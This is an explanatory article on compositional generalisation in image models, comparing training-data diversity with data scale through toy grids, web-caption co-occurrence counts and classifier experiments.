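# Data diversity versus data scale in image models: when more training examples fail to teach new combinations of concepts

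## Combining known concepts, and two ways to enlarge a training set

Compositional generalisation is the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. *Compositional Generalization in Image Captioning* (Nikolaus, Abdou and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a purple dog. Anyone who understands "purple" and "dog" can describe a purple dog the first time they see one. Image models, which label, search or generate pictures, learn from examples, and no training set contains every combination of the things a picture can show. Researchers want to know how well the models handle the missing combinations and what kind of training data helps.

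A toy dataset illustrates the problem. Each image shows one object in one of four colours and one of four shapes. The numbers below are counts of training images.

| | cube | sphere | cone | cylinder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | 96 | 96 | 0 | 0 |
| blue | 0 | 96 | 96 | 0 |
| green | 0 | 0 | 96 | 96 |
| yellow | 96 | 0 | 0 | 96 |

A *concept* is any property that varies between images, and the two concepts here are colour and shape. Red is a *concept value*, one setting of a concept. A *combination* takes one value from each concept, such as red with cube, and each combination has its own cell in the grid. The training images fill eight of the sixteen cells, so the *coverage*, the fraction of all possible combinations that appear in training, is 50%. There are 96 *samples per combination*. Every colour appears with two shapes and every shape with two colours, so the number of *partners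 per value*, written k, is 2. The *concept frequency* of red, the number of training images that contain it, is 192.

The layout follows *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025), which pairs each value of one concept with the next k values of the other, wrapping around at the edge of the grid. Other properties vary freely within each combination. In the paper's worked example, eight positions and twelve rotations give 96 different pictures of each combination and 768 in all.

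Suppose a training set contains blue spheres, blue cones, and red and yellow cubes, but no blue cubes. If the experimenter left out blue cubes on purpose and kept images of them for the test, the blue cube is a *held-out combination*. A model that gets it right generalises compositionally. A training set with half of the possible combinations still covers a fairly large share of them. In a dataset with *combinatorial sparsity*, most possible combinations are rare or absent.

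### Two ways to spend 384 images

Suppose the budget allows 384 more training images. One option is to render the eight existing combinations in eighteen rotations instead of twelve, which raises the number of images per combination from 96 to 144. Another is to keep 96 images per combination and add four new combinations: red cone, blue cylinder, green cube and yellow sphere.

Either way, the dataset grows to 1,152 images. Each value also occurs equally often in both datasets; red, for example, appears in 288 images in each. But coverage stays at 50% in the first and rises to 75% in the second, where each colour appears with three shapes. The blue cube is missing from both, so it can be used to test which enlargement works better. If Uselis and colleagues are right that diversity, not scale, drives this kind of generalisation, the second should. A stricter comparison keeps the total number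 of images fixed. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (Sethi, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) does this, so every rise in coverage leaves fewer samples per combination.

The reason the two might differ is easiest to see on an even emptier grid, with k = 1, where every red object is a cube, every blue one a sphere, and so on. A network can then label the shape of every training image correctly from its colour alone. That shortcut would still work however many red cubes were added, but it would mislabel a red sphere. At k = 2, colour still narrows the shape to two of the four.

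Coverage can change even when the number of partners per value, k, stays the same. On a balanced grid with n values on each side, coverage is k/n. With ten colours and ten shapes, k = 2 gives a coverage of only 20%, although each value has as many partners as in the table above.

### How fast the grid grows

With c concepts of n values each, there are n^c combinations. If the concepts have different numbers of values, the total is the product of those numbers, so eight colours and four shapes make 32 combinations. Adding a third concept with four values, such as size, turns the sixteen cells into 64. Six concepts with ten values each give 10^6, or one million, combinations. At 96 images per cell, that is 96 million images, and a seventh such concept raises the total to 960 million.

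The number of values grows far more slowly, from 60 to 70 in that last step. Ten well-chosen images can show all 60 values of the six-concept grid once, because each image shows one value of every concept, but they leave 999,990 combinations unseen. So a dataset can contain every value and still lack almost all the combinations. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) treats this as the normal situation for modern vision models. The formula somewhat overstates how many combinations a model needs to handle, because it includes some that nobody is likely to ask for, such as electric cheese, along with unusual ones that someone might, such as a melted apple.

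### What counts as success

Experimenters test a model on new images of combinations it saw in training and on images of combinations held out of training. The gap between the two accuracies measures how much worse the model does when a combination is new. If accuracy on the familiar combinations is already poor, accuracy on the held-out ones is little evidence of how well the model combines concepts.

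Researchers can score an answer by its average accuracy over the two concepts or by *joint accuracy*, which requires both values to be right. A model that labels the blue cube "blue sphere" scores 50% on the average and zero jointly. Random guessing on the four-by-four grid gives 25% on the average and 6.25% jointly. A model that always gets the colour right and guesses the shape gets 62.5% on the average, which looks like partial success, but 25% jointly. Joint accuracy can even fall below chance. If a model only answers with combinations from its training set, its joint accuracy on held-out cells is zero, though it may get one value right every time. Uselis and colleagues report the average in their 2025 experiments, while Sethi and colleagues use joint accuracy when they compare coverage with samples per combination, so percentages from the two papers are not directly comparable.

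Nikolaus and colleagues tested new combinations in photographs by picking 24 pairs of concepts, such as "black cat" and "red bus", and removing from the training data the images whose captions contained them. They then counted how often at least one of five generated captions for a test image included the missing pair. Two captioning models scored 3.0% and 6.5%. The better one reached only 33.3% even when trained on the full dataset, because people often describe a bus without mentioning its colour, so 33.3% is a fairer baseline than 100%. A different model, which ranked existing captions instead of writing them, was barely affected by the removal. It scored 46.3% with the pairs removed and 47.0% with them present, on a version of the measure adapted to ranking. Nikolaus and colleagues attribute the captioning models' difficulty mainly to the part that generates language.

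A purple cube would be a different kind of test for the toy model, because its training set contains no purple objects. Sethi and colleagues choose training combinations that include every value at least once, so that they test new pairings rather than new values. In *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters in more than 5,000 training runs on six image datasets. They counted an answer as correct only if every label matched. Almost every model was perfect on combinations it had seen, but none generalised properly to unseen values on any dataset.

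Unseen combinations of seen values came in between, and some were harder than others. In most cases accuracy rose with the number of values that a test image shared with its nearest training image. For example, a small blue cube differs only in colour from a small orange cube seen in training. The test is much harder if training had no small cubes, no blue cubes and no small blue objects. This difference does not arise on a two-concept grid, because a held-out cell always shares exactly one value with its nearest neighbours in training.

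### Classifiers, CLIP and diffusion models

A *classifier* takes an image and returns labels. In their 2025 experiments, Uselis and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network that turns an image into a single list of numbers, called its features. Two small output layers read those features, one to choose the colour and the other to choose the shape. Suppose the training set includes blue objects and cubes but no blue cubes. The colour layer has been trained on blue and the shape layer on cubes, but the features of a blue cube may differ from those of any cube in training, which could lead to wrong labels. Classifiers suit controlled experiments because a researcher can train them from scratch and decide exactly which combinations the training set contains.

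*CLIP* is a family of models that match images with their captions. One network turns an image into a vector, a second turns a text into a vector in the same space, and training aligns the vectors of each image and its caption. To label an image, the user writes candidate captions such as "a photo of a cat" and picks the one whose vector is closest in direction to the image's. Each caption has to fit the images it describes, whatever else they contain. Uselis and colleagues give the example in their 2026 paper of "a photo of a person", which should fit both a cat on a person (common) and a person on a cat (rare). CLIP learns from captioned images gathered from the web, so no experimenter chose which combinations of concepts to include, and finding one that was truly absent takes careful investigation.

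A *diffusion model* generates images by removing noise. In training, a program adds noise to real pictures and the network learns to predict that noise. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes some at each step, usually guided by a text or a label. Sethi and colleagues use 250 steps for a picture of 64 by 64 pixels. Testing a generator reverses the test for a classifier, since the experimenter requests a blue cube and checks the resulting picture. Sethi and colleagues do this with simple programs that compare the object's outline with templates and its colour with a fixed list. A generator can also fail in ways a classifier can't, such as drawing several objects instead of one.

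### What more data should do

People who train image models have good reason to expect more data to help. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) measured how error changes with training set size in four fields, including image processing, and found a power law in each. Roughly, error = E + A/D^b, where D is the amount of data, E is the error that remains however much data is added, and A and b are constants. If b were 0.3, ten times the data would cut the error above E by about half. *Scaling Laws for Data-Efficient Visual Transfer Learning* (2025) describes the same pattern for vision models, where each additional batch of pretraining data brings a smaller gain.

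Similar laws now exist for the other two kinds of model. *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets* (2025) derives them for CLIP. In *Abra*, Chickering, Lin and colleagues (2026) find that text-to-image diffusion models improve as predictably as language models but need about ten times as much data for their size. They advise erring toward more data rather than a larger model.

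Average error on images from the same source as the training set weights each combination by how often it occurs, so an absent combination, such as the blue cube, has a weight of zero. The average error can therefore fall smoothly as the training set grows while accuracy on the absent combinations stays the same.

### The dispute over systematicity

The underlying argument predates these models. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn pointed out that nobody understands "John loves the girl" without also understanding "the girl loves John". They called this property *systematicity*. Someone who learned a language by memorising a phrase book would lack it, because they could know one phrase without understanding any other. Fodor and Pylyshyn explained systematicity by proposing that thoughts, like sentences, consist of reusable parts. The design of a neural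 network doesn't guarantee such parts, so they concluded that networks could at best describe how the brain implements a symbol system. They applied the argument to perception too. An animal without systematicity might learn to choose the picture where the square is larger than the triangle, but never learn to choose the one where the triangle is larger.

Aizawa replied that reusable parts do not guarantee systematicity either, and *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) extends his argument to present-day deep learning. In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) concede that symbolic rules can block some recombinations. But they argue that such rules are always more complicated than rules that block none, so symbolic systems, unlike networks, are systematic by default.

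In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) reported that a standard network could combine known concepts in new ways. They trained it on many miniature languages, in which made-up words stood for coloured discs or for operations such as "repeat three times". The network saw one of the words only on its own and then had to use it in a phrase. Human volunteers gave exactly the right answer 80.7% of the time and the network 82.4%.

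Goodale and Mascarenhas took the version of the model that generalised best and tested it on 100 other phrases from the same kind of language. It was right on 51 of them whichever words stood for whichever colours, and wrong every time on 25. It could learn to repeat a disc two to eight times, the range in its training, but not one time or nine times. When they trained a new model without any rules of length four, it became unreliable at that length. They did not test people on these phrases, though they strongly doubt that people would fail in the same way.

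The two sides also disagree about what would count as an answer. Goodale and Mascarenhas observe that a list of every possible sentence would produce perfect behaviour but would not explain why no mind has only half the list. Experiments with image grids address a narrower question about behaviour, which is what combinations a model gets right after training on particular data. They also use simpler material. Red and cube only have to belong to the same object, whereas "the square is larger than the triangle" has two roles that the shapes can swap, and a list of concept values does not record which shape fills which role.

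## Which combinations occur in web-scale image data

Researchers have to count the combinations in a web dataset after it is collected, usually by searching the captions. Several have searched LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million captioned images. Its makers took the images from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, and used an existing CLIP model to discard those that matched their captions poorly. The captions are alt text, the descriptions people attach to images on web pages, often with little care.

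### The noun-adjective matrix

Uselis and colleagues open their 2025 paper with a picture of LAION-400M as a grid of nouns and adjectives. Each cell records only whether the noun and adjective occur together anywhere in the dataset, so one caption is enough to fill it. Most of the cells are empty. A small example pairs four nouns (seat, apple, bed and cheese) with four adjectives (tiny, liquid, melted and electric). The text cites "tiny seat" and "melted apple" as plausible combinations that are rarely or never observed.

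Uselis and colleagues conclude that most possible combinations will remain underrepresented however large a dataset grows. They add that training on such data makes a model more likely to memorise the frequent combinations instead of learning how concepts combine. Counting captions can't test this second claim, because it is about how models learn.

The first claim is about the data alone, but the matrix only weakly supports it. The paper does not give the number of nouns and adjectives, the share of empty cells, or the counting method. A pair might count only when the adjective describes the noun, or whenever both words appear in the same caption. The length of the word lists matters even more. A list of 100,000 nouns and a list of 10,000 adjectives make a billion cells. If each caption supplied one pair, 400 million captions would leave at least 60% of those cells empty, whatever people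 wrote about. Much shorter lists of common words could leave very few cells empty.

### Counting single concepts

Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) began concept counting on this scale in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*. They asked how much of models' success at supposedly new tasks is due to the tested concepts already being common in the training data.

The 4,029 concepts came from 27 test sets. Some were class names, such as "goldfish", and others were nouns from captions and prompts, such as "man" and "hat" from "A man is wearing a hat". To search the captions, a program reduced words to their dictionary forms and listed the captions containing each one. For a concept of several words, it kept only the captions that contained all of them. To search the images, a tagging model called RAM++ checked each image against the list of concepts. A concept's frequency was the number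 of examples in which both searches found it.

In all five datasets studied, concept frequencies had a long tail, and more than two-thirds of the concepts were almost negligibly rare relative to the size of the dataset. The frequencies were also similar across datasets, although the datasets' makers had collected and cleaned them in different ways. Among four of the datasets, which ranged from 3 million to 400 million examples, the correlations between concept frequencies ranged from 0.63 to 0.97. Collecting more images from the web will therefore probably bring more of the same concepts.

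Udandarao and colleagues then compared these frequencies with the accuracy of CLIP models and found a log-linear relation, accuracy ≈ a + b log₁₀ f, where f is the concept frequency and a and b are constants for a given model and task. Every tenfold increase in f therefore adds about b points. If going from 1,000 to 10,000 examples raised accuracy by five points, the next five would take an increase to 100,000. The relation held when they removed the 50 million training examples most similar to the test sets, and for models trained on 30 million synthetic images and captions. Scores for image generators showed the same pattern.

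They also built a test from 290 of the rarest concepts, including eggnog and the wormsnake. On this test, 40 CLIP models had accuracy up to 20 percentage points lower than on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 object classes. The gap was smaller for more capable models.

These counts are for single concepts. The count for "red" is the same whether the red things are all cubes or have a hundred different shapes, so such counts can't distinguish the two enlargements of the toy dataset in the previous section, which differ only in coverage and samples per combination. The method could also count pairs, as it already does when it finds the captions that contain both "brushing" and "teeth", but Udandarao and colleagues used it this way only for phrases that a test set treated as one concept.

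The log-linear relation also isn't evidence for scale over diversity. A word that appears in a million captions has had far more chances to appear with different partners than a word that appears in a thousand. Concept frequency and the number of partners per value therefore probably rise together on the web, and a correlation with one may partly be due to the other.

### An illustrative calculation

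How much a larger dataset helps depends on how many concepts must appear together in the same image. Suppose that each of 400 million captions in a hypothetical dataset contains one of 10,000 nouns and one of 1,000 adjectives, drawn independently. Both nouns and adjectives follow *Zipf's law*, under which a word's frequency is proportional to 1/r, where r is its rank. The tenth most common noun is then a tenth as frequent as the most common one.

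To turn these frequencies into probabilities, divide by the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... over the whole list. The sum is about 9.79 for 10,000 words and 7.49 for 1,000. For a noun and an adjective halfway down their lists:

- Noun of rank 5,000: 1 / (5,000 × 9.79) ≈ 0.0000204
- Adjective of rank 500: 1 / (500 × 7.49) ≈ 0.000267
- Expected captions with both: 400,000,000 × 0.0000204 × 0.000267 ≈ 2.2

If each caption also contains a second adjective from another list of the same kind, and we again take the word of rank 500, the expected count falls by another factor of about 3,700.

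| Expected captions containing | 400 million captions | 4 billion captions |
|---|---|---|
| the noun | 8,200 | 82,000 |
| the noun and one adjective | 2.2 | 22 |
| the noun and both adjectives | 0.0006 | 0.006 |

None of these words is rare by itself. The noun appears in thousands of captions, and each adjective appears in more than 100,000. With ten times more data, the pair goes from almost no captions to a usable handful, but the triple is still absent. A dataset would need nearly 700 billion captions before we could expect even one to contain the triple.

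Under the same assumptions, about 13% of the 10 million possible pairs would be missing from 400 million captions, and fewer than one in 10,000 from 4 billion. There are 10 billion possible triples, however, so 400 million captions with one triple each could cover at most 4% of them, and 4 billion could cover at most 40%. Actual coverage would be much lower because the common triples would repeat.

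So the claim that no dataset will be large enough is much stronger for combinations of three or more concepts than for pairs. The calculation also suggests that if the LAION-400M matrix is about as large as this imaginary grid, chance alone would leave few of its cells empty. Most of the empty cells would then exist because people don't put the words together, as with "liquid" and "bed", and more captions of the same kind would fill them slowly or not at all.

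### Counts of real combinations

*CREPE* (2023) split the captions of LAION-400M and two smaller datasets into objects, attributes and relations to build tests from combinations that each dataset did or did not contain. More recently, *SuperCLIP* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives counts from a search of 10 million captions in DataComp-1B, a web dataset of about 1.3 billion images. The search first required two words to appear together, then added another condition.

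| Words | Captions | Added condition | Captions left |
|---|---|---|---|
| man, newspaper | 333 | real or statue | 6 |
| bear, river | 219 | inside or outside | 2 |
| man, mirror | 1,216 | sitting or standing | 19 |

The extra condition reduces the counts by a factor of 55 to 110. This is a much smaller reduction than in the calculation, partly because either of two words satisfies the condition. If the other captions in DataComp-1B are similar, the full dataset has nearly 800 captions of the first kind, so the combination does occur, but rarely.

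Zhao and colleagues argue that this is still too few because CLIP learns by comparing each image with the captions in the same batch, often 16,000 or more. The model learns the difference between a man with a newspaper and a statue of a man with a newspaper more easily when both are in one batch. At six captions in 10 million, only about one in a hundred batches of 16,000 would contain even one such caption. Adding data with the same mix of captions doesn't change that rate.

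Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, carried out a much broader count. They took the 21,718 words that occur more than 10,000 times in LAION-400M, which form about 236 million possible pairs, and counted how often each pair shares a caption. They do not report how many pairs never do. For each pair they calculated the *pointwise mutual information*, or PMI:

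PMI(a, b) = log [ p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)) ]

Here p(a, b) is the probability that both words appear, and p(a) p(b) is what that probability would be if the words were independent. The PMI is positive when two words appear together more often than they would if independent, and negative when they do so less often. It is zero for every pair in the Zipf calculation, which assumes that words are independent. PMI therefore separates the rarity of a pair from the rarity of its words, which concept frequency can't do.

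To test whether this affects a model, Qu and Xie chose 200,000 word pairs in which one word names an ImageNet class, including some pairs that never occur in LAION-400M. They generated an image of each pair and tested whether a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M could identify the class. Accuracy rose with the PMI of the pair (a correlation of 0.97) and was 14 points lower for the bottom 5% of PMI values than for the top 5%. For instance, CLIP was worse at recognising a broom next to something that seldom shares a caption with brooms. The gap was similar across model sizes, at 14.8 points for the smallest of four models and 13.4 for the largest.

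An image generator may draw unusual pairs badly, which would also make them harder to recognise. Qu and Xie therefore also pasted small pictures of objects into real ImageNet photographs. The correlation fell to 0.75 and the gap to 10 points, but both remained, which makes it more likely that the effect comes from the pairing itself.

Their results also suggest that different web datasets lack the same pairs. They tested two versions of LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images. One version used a CLIP trained on LAION-400M, and the other used OpenAI's original CLIP, whose training data are not public. The pair counts from LAION-400M predicted the accuracy of the two versions almost equally well.

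Rare combinations can also be less varied. *Where Do Images Come From?* (2026) looked at pairs of an entity and a country, such as houses or beaches in different countries. In DataComp-1B, countries with more images of an entity usually had more varied images of it. The rank correlation averaged 0.67 across 20 entities, ranging from −0.29 for toilets to 1.0 for hills. In the toy grid, by contrast, every combination came in the same positions and rotations, so rare and common combinations could differ only in their number of images.

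### What caption counts miss

All these pair counts rely on captions, which leave out most of what a picture shows. *DOS* (2025) found that more than 63% of the captions in LAION-400M contain fewer than three noun phrases. If a photograph of a red bus is captioned only "bus", the caption count misses that example of "red" and "bus" together. Qu and Xie assume that a caption's words accurately reflect what the image shows, and they acknowledge that this is hard to check without human labels. The problem applies equally to longer phrases, such as the combinations of a number and an object that *When Do Diffusion Models learn to Generate Multiple Objects?* (2026) counts in the captions of LAION-2B, a larger LAION dataset.

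Udandarao and colleagues measured part of the mismatch by comparing the concepts in each image with those in its caption. The two had no concept in common in 5% of the examples in LAION-400M and 36% of those in YFCC-15M, a dataset from the photo site Flickr. The share of incomplete captions must be considerably higher, because this measure misses cases like the red bus, where the image and caption share "bus".

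Caption counts can also include combinations that the image doesn't show. A program that only checks whether words share a caption would record a blue car from "A red car outside a blue house". Such errors inflate the counts, while omissions lower them, and none of these studies measures how far the two cancel out.

Many empty cells, like the one for electric cheese, also don't matter. *Do Image-Text Metrics Respect Semantic Invariances?* (2026), which builds test captions from adjectives and nouns, screens out implausible pairs such as "angry chair". But which combinations matter depends on the application. Uselis and colleagues (2026) mention "a pink cat on the moon" as something few datasets could be expected to contain. A photo search engine may never need it, but people ask image generators for such things.

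The absence of a combination from the training data does not by itself show that a model will fail on it. Qu and Xie's 14-point gap is a relative loss of about 30%, so CLIP still recognised many objects in unusual combinations. *Language Plays a Pivotal Role in the Object-Attribute Compositional Generalization of CLIP* (2024) tested attribute-object pairs that were unlikely to be in the training data, and CLIP models trained on the largest datasets did far better than those trained on smaller ones. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* found that CLIP's accuracy on pairs of objects that never occur together in the training data depends predictably on how often each object occurs individually.

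## Image classifiers trained on part of a grid of combinations

Researchers don't choose which combinations a web dataset lacks, so they can't tell from web data alone how much a missing combination harms a model. For their 2025 paper, Uselis and colleagues trained classifiers from scratch on datasets they had built, choosing which combinations to include.

### The (n, k) design

Each experiment uses two concepts with n values each. The training cells follow the same wrap-around pattern as in the toy grid of colours and shapes, where n = 4 and k = 2, and the test images come from the remaining cells. This gives nk training combinations and n(n − k) test combinations, or eight of each in the toy grid. Every value appears equally often, so a model gains nothing by favouring some values over others. If a concept has more than n values, the experimenters pick n evenly spaced ones. Properties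 outside the grid, such as position or background, have no labels.

| Dataset | Images | Concepts | Most values of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored-MNIST | handwritten digits in colour | digit, colour | 10 |
| Shapes3D | an object between coloured walls and floor | size, object hue | 8 |
| dSprites | a heart | size, orientation | 6 |
| FunnySprites | abstract shapes traced through 5 to 15 points | shape, colour | 14 |
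| PUG | rendered animals in various settings | animal, background | 60 |

They used only the heart from dSprites, because a symmetrical shape can look the same at several orientations. They list the second concept in FunnySprites, their own dataset, as colour, but elsewhere discuss results for orientation.

The ResNet-50 had two output layers and trained for 100 passes through the data. To give the models every chance to succeed, the experimenters measured accuracy on the test combinations during training and kept the version with the highest average. Someone building a real system couldn't do this, because they would have no images of the missing combinations to test on. This choice makes the failures more convincing, but the successes may be somewhat better than a user of the same data would get.

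### Failure with three values

With n = 3 and k = 2, the networks were almost perfect on new images of familiar combinations. On unseen combinations, digit recognition accuracy on Colored-MNIST fell to roughly 22%, below the 33% expected from guessing among three digits.

A network can do worse than guessing here because colour is a misleading clue. Each test image on this grid shows the one digit that never had that colour in training. Suppose the digits are 0, 1 and 2, and the red digits in training are all 0s and 1s. A network that has learned to use colour as evidence will rule out 2 for any red digit, but every red digit in the test is a 2.

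Recognition fell by different amounts for the two concepts, which an average over both doesn't show. In every dataset, recognition of at least one concept fell only slightly, by between 3% (orientation in FunnySprites) and 17% (object hue in Shapes3D).

### More images of the same three combinations

To test scale directly, Uselis and colleagues set n = 3 and k = 1, so training included only three combinations. They trained on 7,500, 15,000 and 30,000 images from Shapes3D and Colored-MNIST, stopping at 30,000 because these datasets have no more unique images of three combinations. For dSprites and FunnySprites, they used up to 120,000 images. They left out PUG because it had too few. Accuracy on unseen combinations remained 60–80% below accuracy on familiar ones, and they concluded that more data of the same kind is not enough.

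This is weak evidence about scale in general, because the model could not have learned the task from any number of these images. With k = 1, the two concepts are perfectly confounded. If the three combinations are red cubes, blue spheres and green cones, then every image has the same number for its colour label and its shape label. The two output layers receive the same features and have identical targets for every training image, so training pushes them towards the same answers. Nothing in the data indicates that one layer should respond to colour and the other to shape.

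In the test, the two labels always differ. A red sphere, for example, has colour label 0 and shape label 1. If both layers give the same answer, at most one is right, so their average accuracy can't exceed 50%, and the test design makes a drop of about 50 points almost inevitable.

The experiment shows that enlarging a dataset does not remove a perfect correlation between two concepts. But the argument against scale is about datasets like LAION-400M, where most of the common words appear with many other words. Testing that argument requires k to be at least 2.

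### More combinations with the same number of images

Uselis and colleagues also varied the number of combinations. They report exact accuracies for a few of these runs, including some with a vision transformer (ViT), which processes an image as a set of patches. The number of images per combination below is the total number of images divided by the number of training combinations.

| Dataset and network | Partners per value | Coverage | Training images | Images per combination | Accuracy on unseen combinations |
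|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored-MNIST, ResNet-50 | 4 of 10 | 40% | 60,000 | 1,500 | 66.0% |
| Colored-MNIST, ViT | 4 of 10 | 40% | 60,000 | 1,500 | 71.0% |
| Colored-MNIST, ResNet-50 | 8 of 10 | 80% | 60,000 | 750 | 95.1% |
| Colored-MNIST, ViT | 8 of 10 | 80% | 60,000 | 750 | 94.5% |
| FunnySprites, ResNet-50 | 13 of 14 | 93% | 60,000 | 330 | 80.1% |
| FunnySprites, ViT | 13 of 14 | 93% | 60,000 | 330 | 66.0% |
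| FunnySprites, ViT | 13 of 14 | 93% | 120,000 | 659 | 57.3% |

The Colored-MNIST rows are much better evidence for diversity than the volume test. The total stays at 60,000 images, so doubling the partners halves the number per combination, yet ResNet-50's error falls from 34% to 4.9%. If the model always recognised the colour, its accuracy on digits alone would have risen from 32% to about 90%.

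Across the datasets, accuracy on unseen combinations was near chance when coverage was below 10%, 60–80% when it was between 25% and 75%, and above 90% on most datasets when it was higher. At those higher coverages, the networks' internal representations had also become close to additive. Results at the same coverage can differ considerably between datasets. On FunnySprites, ResNet-50 got a fifth of the answers wrong even when training left out only one of each value's possible pairings.

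In this design, the test combinations change along with the training combinations. On Colored-MNIST, the test covers 60 combinations at k = 4 but only 20 of those 60 at k = 8. If those 20 are easier than the other 40, part of the rise in accuracy comes from the easier test. An easier test is unlikely to account for a gain of 29 points, but only testing on the same combinations at both values of k can rule it out.

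In another series, Uselis and colleagues raised n while keeping the total number of images fixed and leaving out one partner per value (k = n − 1). Accuracy improved. They attribute this to the larger number of values, but coverage also rose, from 67% at n = 3 to 90% at n = 10, so the improvement could be due to either or both.

### Why coverage is not the whole story

A further set of runs raised n while keeping k the same, which reduced coverage. Accuracy on unseen combinations still rose with n on Shapes3D, dSprites, FunnySprites and Colored-MNIST. Easier guessing can't explain this, since chance accuracy is 1/n, which falls as n rises.

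The networks combined concepts better as the grid grew, which is odd if we think of missing combinations only as misleading correlations. In a balanced grid, knowing one value narrows the other from n possibilities to k, which provides log₂(n/k) bits of information. At k = 2, that is 1 bit for n = 4 and about 2.3 bits for n = 10. Colour therefore becomes a stronger clue to shape as the grid grows, so on this view the networks should have relied on it more.

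As n grows, the number of training combinations rises, from 8 to 20 in this example. The network also has to tell more values apart, and for concepts such as size, evenly spaced values lie closer together. Uselis and colleagues do not isolate which of these changes helps, and they state a fixed total number of images for the series with k = n − 1 but not for this one. Still, the result means that percentage coverage is a poor target by itself, because a network may learn more from a large grid with 20% coverage than from a small one with 50%.

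Accuracy also depends on which combinations are in the training set. Camposampiero and colleagues tested networks on three or more concepts, keeping the numbers of images and combinations fixed, and found that accuracy varied with how many values a test image shared with a training image. On dSprites and Shapes3D, most of the networks were almost perfect when a test image shared several values with some training image, but struggled when it could share only one.

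### Extra images when the concepts are not confounded

The last two rows of the accuracy table compare different numbers of images at high coverage. Doubling the images from 60,000 to 120,000 lowered the ViT's accuracy from 66.0% to 57.3%. The two concepts are almost independent here, so the objection to the k = 1 test doesn't apply. But this is one comparison with one kind of network on 14 unseen combinations, and ResNet-50, which did better on this dataset, has no matching run. The result is evidence that extra images failed to help in this case, but it doesn't establish that they generally do harm.

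In Uselis and colleagues' figures, the ViT outperforms ResNet-50 in only one configuration, Colored-MNIST at 40% coverage, where it leads by five points. They say it did not outperform ResNet-50 in any configuration they tested.

Another volume test used MPI3D, a dataset of photographs of real objects that vary systematically in shape, colour, size and camera viewpoint. With n = 3 and k = 2, ResNet-50 had trouble recognising shape in unseen combinations. More images of the six training combinations did not improve its accuracy, but adding values or partners did, so the pattern isn't limited to computer graphics.

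At k = 2, each colour appears with two shapes, so the output layers have different targets and a network that learned each concept separately would succeed. This makes MPI3D a fairer test of scale than the three-combination experiment. But the grid is still tiny, and it has the same problem as the digits, because each colour is missing only the shape that the test will show. The most informative experiment would add images at moderate coverage, such as 40% on Colored-MNIST, where the networks have learned something about combining concepts but still have much room to improve.

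### An earlier experiment with cars and viewpoints

The main comparison, between training sets with the same number of images but different numbers of combinations, goes back at least to 2020. That year, in *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations*, Madan, Henry and colleagues asked whether a convolutional neural network (CNN), such as ResNet, could recognise a Ford Thunderbird from the side if it had seen Thunderbirds only from the front and Mitsubishi Lancers only from the side. The networks had to name both the object and the viewpoint.

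They rendered street scenes with five car models and five ranges of viewpoint, for 25 combinations. They also used photographs of toy vehicles on a turntable, with six categories and six viewpoints, and handwritten digits in nine positions or nine sizes. For each dataset, they held out the same combinations throughout, one per row and column of the grid. They then varied how many of the remaining combinations the training set covered, from fewer to more, while keeping the number of images constant.

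When the same number of training images was spread over more combinations, accuracy on the held-out combinations rose substantially in every dataset. The test combinations were fixed, so easier tests can't explain the gain. Accuracy on new images of familiar combinations fell somewhat because the original task became harder, so diversity was a disadvantage for anyone who needed only those combinations.

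Madan and colleagues also tested whether the added combinations helped only because they were similar to the held-out ones, as a car seen from 20 degrees looks much like one seen from 30. They ran a version of the experiment that started with the viewpoints closest to the held-out ones, and accuracy still rose as they added increasingly distant ones.

They chose the dataset sizes by adding images until accuracy on the held-out combinations stopped improving, which took 3,400 images for the cars and 70,000 for the toy vehicles. Adding combinations at those same sizes then raised accuracy, so more diversity helped where more images apparently no longer did. However, they do not state what coverage they used when choosing the sizes, so a larger dataset might still have helped at a different coverage.

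Kapl, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?*, made the same kind of comparison using more complicated scenes, in which a network answers questions about several objects. In CLEVRTex, one of their three visual worlds, shape, size and material combine into 192 kinds of object. They reserved 20% of the kinds for testing and made three training sets of 40,000 images, each with roughly half as many kinds as the one before. The networks received image features from DINOv2, a model already trained on other images.

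| Visual world | Most kinds of object | About half | About a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVRTex | 85.4% | 70.3% | 55.4% |
| Super-CLEVR | 68.1% | 63.0% | 51.7% |
| MOVi-C | 60.0% | 56.0% | 54.0% |

The larger of two answering networks reached these accuracies on questions about scenes of unseen kinds of object. By contrast, its accuracy on familiar kinds rose as diversity fell, as in the car experiment.

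Kapl and colleagues also trained a network that received an exact list of each object's properties instead of an image. It was nearly perfect on familiar kinds of object with every training set. On the unseen kinds in CLEVRTex, it was almost perfect after training on the most diverse set but notably worse after training on smaller ones. Since this network never had to recognise anything, recognition errors can't be the only reason for the failures. A network can also learn to rely on particular combinations of properties when it works out an answer from them.

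### One shared network or two separate ones

Uselis and colleagues describe their single ResNet-50 with two output layers as an optimistic choice, because both tasks can reuse the same features. The car experiment suggests that this sharing instead hurts accuracy on new combinations. Madan and colleagues compared shared networks with pairs of separate ones, in which one network learned the object and the other the viewpoint. The shared networks were equally or slightly more accurate on familiar combinations, but the separate ones were much more accurate on held-out combinations, where accuracy fell gradually as the two tasks shared more layers.

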